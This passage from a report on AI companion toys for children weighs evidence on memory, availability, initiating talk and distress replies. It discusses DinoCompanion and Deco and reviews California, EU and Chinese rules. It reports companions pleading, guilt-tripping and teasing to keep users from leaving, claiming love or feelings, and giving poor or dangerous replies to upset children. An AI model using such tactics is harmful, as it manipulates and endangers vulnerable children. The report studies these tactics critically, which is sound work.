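Common Sense Media says companies create emotional bonds through features such as remembering conversations, using the child's name and personalising replies. It also argues that companies can use children's attachment to sell subscriptions. But neither Kory Westlund's experiment with Tega nor earlier robot studies isolated memory as a cause of attachment.

The privacy argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on how memory affects the bond. In Common Sense Media's poll, 42 per cent of parents wanted AI toys to save no data. Another 27 per cent would accept storage if they could view and delete the data, and 19 per cent only if it stayed on the device.

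These answers suggest leaving memory off until a parent turns it on, and then letting the family see and erase what the toy has stored. The evidence does not go far enough to support a ban on memory. Without it, a toy could not keep a record that a child is afraid of dogs, or detect that she has mentioned the same bully every day for a week. Parental access also has a drawback, since a twelve-year-old may not want her mother to read what she told a chatbot about a friend. For older children, showing parents a list of stored facts might be a better compromise than showing them full transcripts.

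A tester could tell the toy about a made-up pet, delete the record and ask about the pet a week later. This would show whether the toy still uses the information, but someone would have to inspect the company's servers to find out whether the company still has it.

### Unlimited availability and starting conversations

Constant availability isn't a fault in attachment theory, and De Freitas would keep it in AI companions. But a machine that can talk for hours may take up time that a comfort blanket leaves free. No trial has tested this with children, and the links found in adults were weak.

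Common Sense Media found that some toys sold as always-available companions limit free use to 30 hours a month, or about an hour a day. When parents can pay to remove a limit, it protects the company's income more than the child, and the company has a reason to want children to reach the limit.

A daily limit that is on by default, and that parents can change, would be a reasonable precaution. The toy should finish the story or sentence before it stops. A child who wakes at night may find her bear silent but can still hug it, whereas a teenager in distress has nothing to hold when a chatbot stops responding. A route to human help should therefore stay open after the limit. Testers could try to get round the limit by pleading, changing the clock or opening a second account.

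A toy that speaks first, as Bondu did in testing, raises a different problem because the child no longer decides when the conversation begins. Speaking first may also strengthen a bond. *Deco* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which chatbots that made contact first seemed more like genuine social partners. This research gives a reason to study the effect in children, but it isn't evidence of harm.

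The simplest rule is that the toy waits for the child to start an interaction, except for reminders a parent has set. A child building a tower with her brother gains little from a bear that asks what she is doing. Quiet children, or those with speech difficulties, may benefit from encouragement, so the toy could still prompt a child during a game she has started. A tester can check whether a toy follows this rule by leaving it switched on in an empty room for an afternoon, and whether a chatbot does by counting the notifications it sends to an unused phone over a week.

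### Replies to distress and dependence on servers

There is good evidence that AI toys sometimes respond badly to a child's distress, but none on whether this does lasting damage. Companies should have to fix these responses anyway, because a product that invites children to confide in it should respond adequately when they do.

A young child's toy could acknowledge what she has said and suggest finding an adult. It shouldn't do this for every grumble, or she may stop telling it anything. A teenager who may be in danger needs a quick route to a person who can help. Telling a parent will often be right, but it could make matters worse if the child fears that parent, and it could discourage a teenager from saying anything.

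Testers should use recordings of children's voices, including mumbled and tearful ones, because a typed test would miss mishearings like Gabbo's.

Moxie's closure and the studies of adults whose chatbots changed are enough to justify requiring companies whose companions depend on their servers to give advance notice and keep some functions working offline. De Freitas also recommends avoiding abrupt updates. Offline functions may make a toy more expensive, and software that no longer receives updates can become unsafe. A regulator could test the offline functions by disconnecting the toy before it goes on sale. It could also ask the company to deposit with a third party the software families would need if the company closed.

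| Feature | Strength of the evidence | Smallest useful limit | Main cost | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of love or friendship | Moderate for closeness at ages 11–15 | Kindness without claims of love, except in games | Some children may feel rebuffed | Say affectionate things and count the replies |
| Claims to have feelings | Moderate for trust at ages 8–10, mixed for closeness | Truthful answers to sincere questions | A less lifelike toy | Ask about feelings early and late in a conversation |
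| Pleas, guilt and teasers at goodbye | Strong in adults, untested in children | One short goodbye, then silence | Almost none | Repeat the farewell audit with children's phrases |
| Memory | Weak for bonding, stronger for privacy | Off by default, visible and erasable | The toy forgets useful things | Delete an invented fact and inspect the servers |
| Unlimited availability | Weak | A default limit that parents can change | Silence when the child wants company | Try to get round the limit |
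| Starting conversations | Weak | The child speaks first | Less encouragement for quiet children | Leave the toy in an empty room |
| Poor replies to distress | Strong that failures occur, none on lasting effects | Acknowledge the distress and involve a person | False alarms and less privacy | Play recordings of upset children |
| Dependence on servers | Case reports and studies of adults | Notice and basic offline functions | More expensive toys, ageing software | Disconnect the toy |

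### Avoiding AI toys or designing better ones

Common Sense Media would rather keep AI toys away from children aged five and under than rely on design limits, and it urges caution for ages six to twelve. One of its reasons is that younger children cannot reliably distinguish AI from real people. This claim may be too broad, since children of this age know a lot about pretending, but they have had little practice with a toy that says it is real. No study has compared harm at different ages, so the cut-off is a judgement about who is most vulnerable. The organisation accepts that better toys could in theory help children if they did not foster dependence, added to human contact instead of replacing it, and gave children a truthful account of what AI is.

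The Cambridge researchers recommend restrictions rather than a ban. They want limits on how far toys encourage children to befriend or confide in them, clearer privacy policies, and tighter control over outside companies' access to AI models. They also want safety labels that parents can recognise in a shop. Nearly half of the early years practitioners they surveyed did not know where to find reliable information on AI safety for young children. The researchers say that before selling a toy, manufacturers should test it with children and consult safeguarding specialists. They suggest that parents keep the toy in a shared room and play with it alongside their child, which is easy to follow and useful whichever features turn out to matter.

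Some engineers want to put attachment theory into the machine instead. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *DINOCOMPANION*, describe a robot meant to comfort children and encourage them to explore, as a secure parent would. They collected recordings of 128 pairs of caregivers and children aged two to ten, and had annotators rate possible replies for how preferable and how risky they were. Training then favours replies with a high score on this formula:

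score = preference − λ₀(1 + *u*) × risk

Preference runs from 1 to 7 and risk from 0 to 4. The number λ₀ sets how heavily risk counts, and *u* measures the model's uncertainty. Suppose a child asks for one more story after lights-out. In this invented example, a thrilling story gets 6 for preference and 2 for risk, while a calm goodnight gets 5 and 0. If λ₀ is 0.45, the researchers' starting weight, and there is no uncertainty (*u* = 0), the story scores 5.1 and the goodnight 5. If *u* rises to 1, the risk penalty doubles and the story's score drops to 4.2, below the goodnight's.

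The formula sensibly makes the model more cautious when its predictions are uncertain. But the result depends heavily on a number that somebody has to choose, and on whether the annotators saw keeping a child awake as a risk.

On the team's own benchmark, DinoCompanion scored 57.15 per cent overall, compared with 53.43 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50.57 for GPT-4o. For secure base behaviour it scored 72.99 per cent, close to human experts' 78.4. The benchmark tests the model on recorded scenarios, so it doesn't measure whether a real child becomes bolder when the robot is there.

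DinoCompanion is also meant to detect insecure attachment and harmful remarks by caregivers. Even the Strange Situation does not yield a diagnosis, so a toy that flags these problems from snatches of conversation could easily alarm parents for no reason.

Jiang and colleagues' app, Deco, creates a digital version of an object that a person already loves, such as a plush seal. The digital version talks through the phone, remembers shared experiences and has activities of its own, while the object itself contains no electronics. In a laboratory comparison, 25 people rated Deco above a personalised companion with no physical counterpart on all six measures of companionship. Seventeen people then used it for a week and reported somewhat better wellbeing afterwards (p = 0.040), but there was no comparison group.

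One clear advantage of this design is that a child keeps her original toy seal if the company closes. But the seal may no longer feel complete to her. Participants said that the app's activities made the physical object seem more alive, so it might seem less alive without the app. A child may also disagree with the app about who her seal is. The design grew out of interviews with nine adults aged 20 to 32, most of whom were attached to one particular object and its history. Before anyone offers such an app to a five-year-old, researchers should find out whether the toy still comforts her after the app's voice has stopped.

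### California's chatbot and toy laws

California has gone furthest in turning these concerns into law. The governor signed SB 243, the state's companion chatbot law, in October 2025 (California Governor's Office, 2025). It covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. When operators know a user is a minor, they must disclose that the user is talking to AI and repeat the notice every three hours, according to Briefly's *Gov. Newsom vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots*. They must also have procedures for preventing self-harm.

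A child who chats for half an hour at a time would never see the three-hour reminder. The wording may matter more than the timing. Van Straten and colleagues note that in earlier studies, telling children that a robot was a machine, or showing them how it worked, had little effect on how they saw it. Explaining that it had no feelings or self-awareness changed their views much more. Telling children only that "this is AI" may therefore be less useful than telling them it has no feelings or self-awareness.

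On the day SB 243's signing was reported, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill. It would have barred companies from offering chatbots to under-18s unless they could ensure the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations. Newsday (2025) reported that Newsom feared the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban". An earlier draft would have banned "emotionally manipulative" chatbots for children, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). That ban might have covered the tactics in the farewell audit.

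Newsom signed two further laws on 10 September 2026. SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after a Californian teenager who died by suicide, strengthens SB 243. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, report that it requires age verification, default limits on how long a child can chat, and a documented assessment of risks to children. Operators must also undergo independent child safety audits, which no other American state requires. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the operator must alert the parents, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. OpenAI supported the law.

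SB 1119 addresses availability and distress. The audits could be its most valuable part, because outsiders can't otherwise check whether a company has kept its promise of a gentle goodbye or a deleted memory.

The other law, SB 867, bans toys that contain a companion chatbot. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), forbids anyone to make or sell such a toy, or to possess one with intent to sell it, until 1 January 2031. Families can keep the toys they already own. Senator Steve Padilla's office says the ban lasts four years, so it starts at the beginning of 2027.

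The law defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16, so putting "13+" on the box makes no difference. The ban seems to cover Gabbo and Miko 3. It does not cover a robot dog that only barks or a chatbot on a phone. A talking toy that keeps no memory between conversations might also be exempt, because the law covers only toys that can sustain a relationship. The ban therefore removes every feature in the table from the toys it covers but leaves them available to a child with a phone, subject to SB 243 and SB 1119.

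The children's charity Children Now sponsored the bill, and the state's retailers' association opposed it, according to a California Legislature analysis. In a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version, the bill's author based the case for it on a teenager's death after a relationship with a phone chatbot and on toys that had given dangerous or sexual advice. These are serious safety concerns, but they are not evidence that children's attachments to talking toys are harmful.

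Supporters say the pause will give the state time to set standards. Good standards would need trials comparing talking toys with silent ones, but the new section has no exception for research, so it might stop Californian researchers from building talking toys to test.

### Rules in Washington, Brussels and Beijing

Lawmakers elsewhere had taken several other approaches by the end of 2025, though some of their proposals may have changed since. The GUARD Act, introduced in the US Senate in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to state regularly that they are not human. It would cover the phone apps that California's toy ban leaves out.

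The European Union's AI Act already prohibits AI systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit vulnerabilities due to age, in ways likely to cause significant harm. A companion that pleads with a child to stay could fall under this ban, but a regulator would have to show the harm, and the farewell experiments measured only how much longer adults stayed and how many more messages they sent. The Act also requires that people be told they are dealing with AI. The EU's new toy safety regulation, which applies from August 2030, requires manufacturers to consider risks to children's mental health as well as their physical safety. This could cover any feature of a talking toy, depending on how strictly regulators interpret it.

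Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 come closest to a feature-by-feature approach. They would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use, a guardian's consent before a minor uses an emotional companion, and a human to take over when a user talks about suicide. They would also bar companions from obstructing a user who wants to leave. Depending on how officials interpreted "obstruct", that could cover the arm-grabbing and pleading in the farewell audit but not the "one more thing" reply, which kept people longest.
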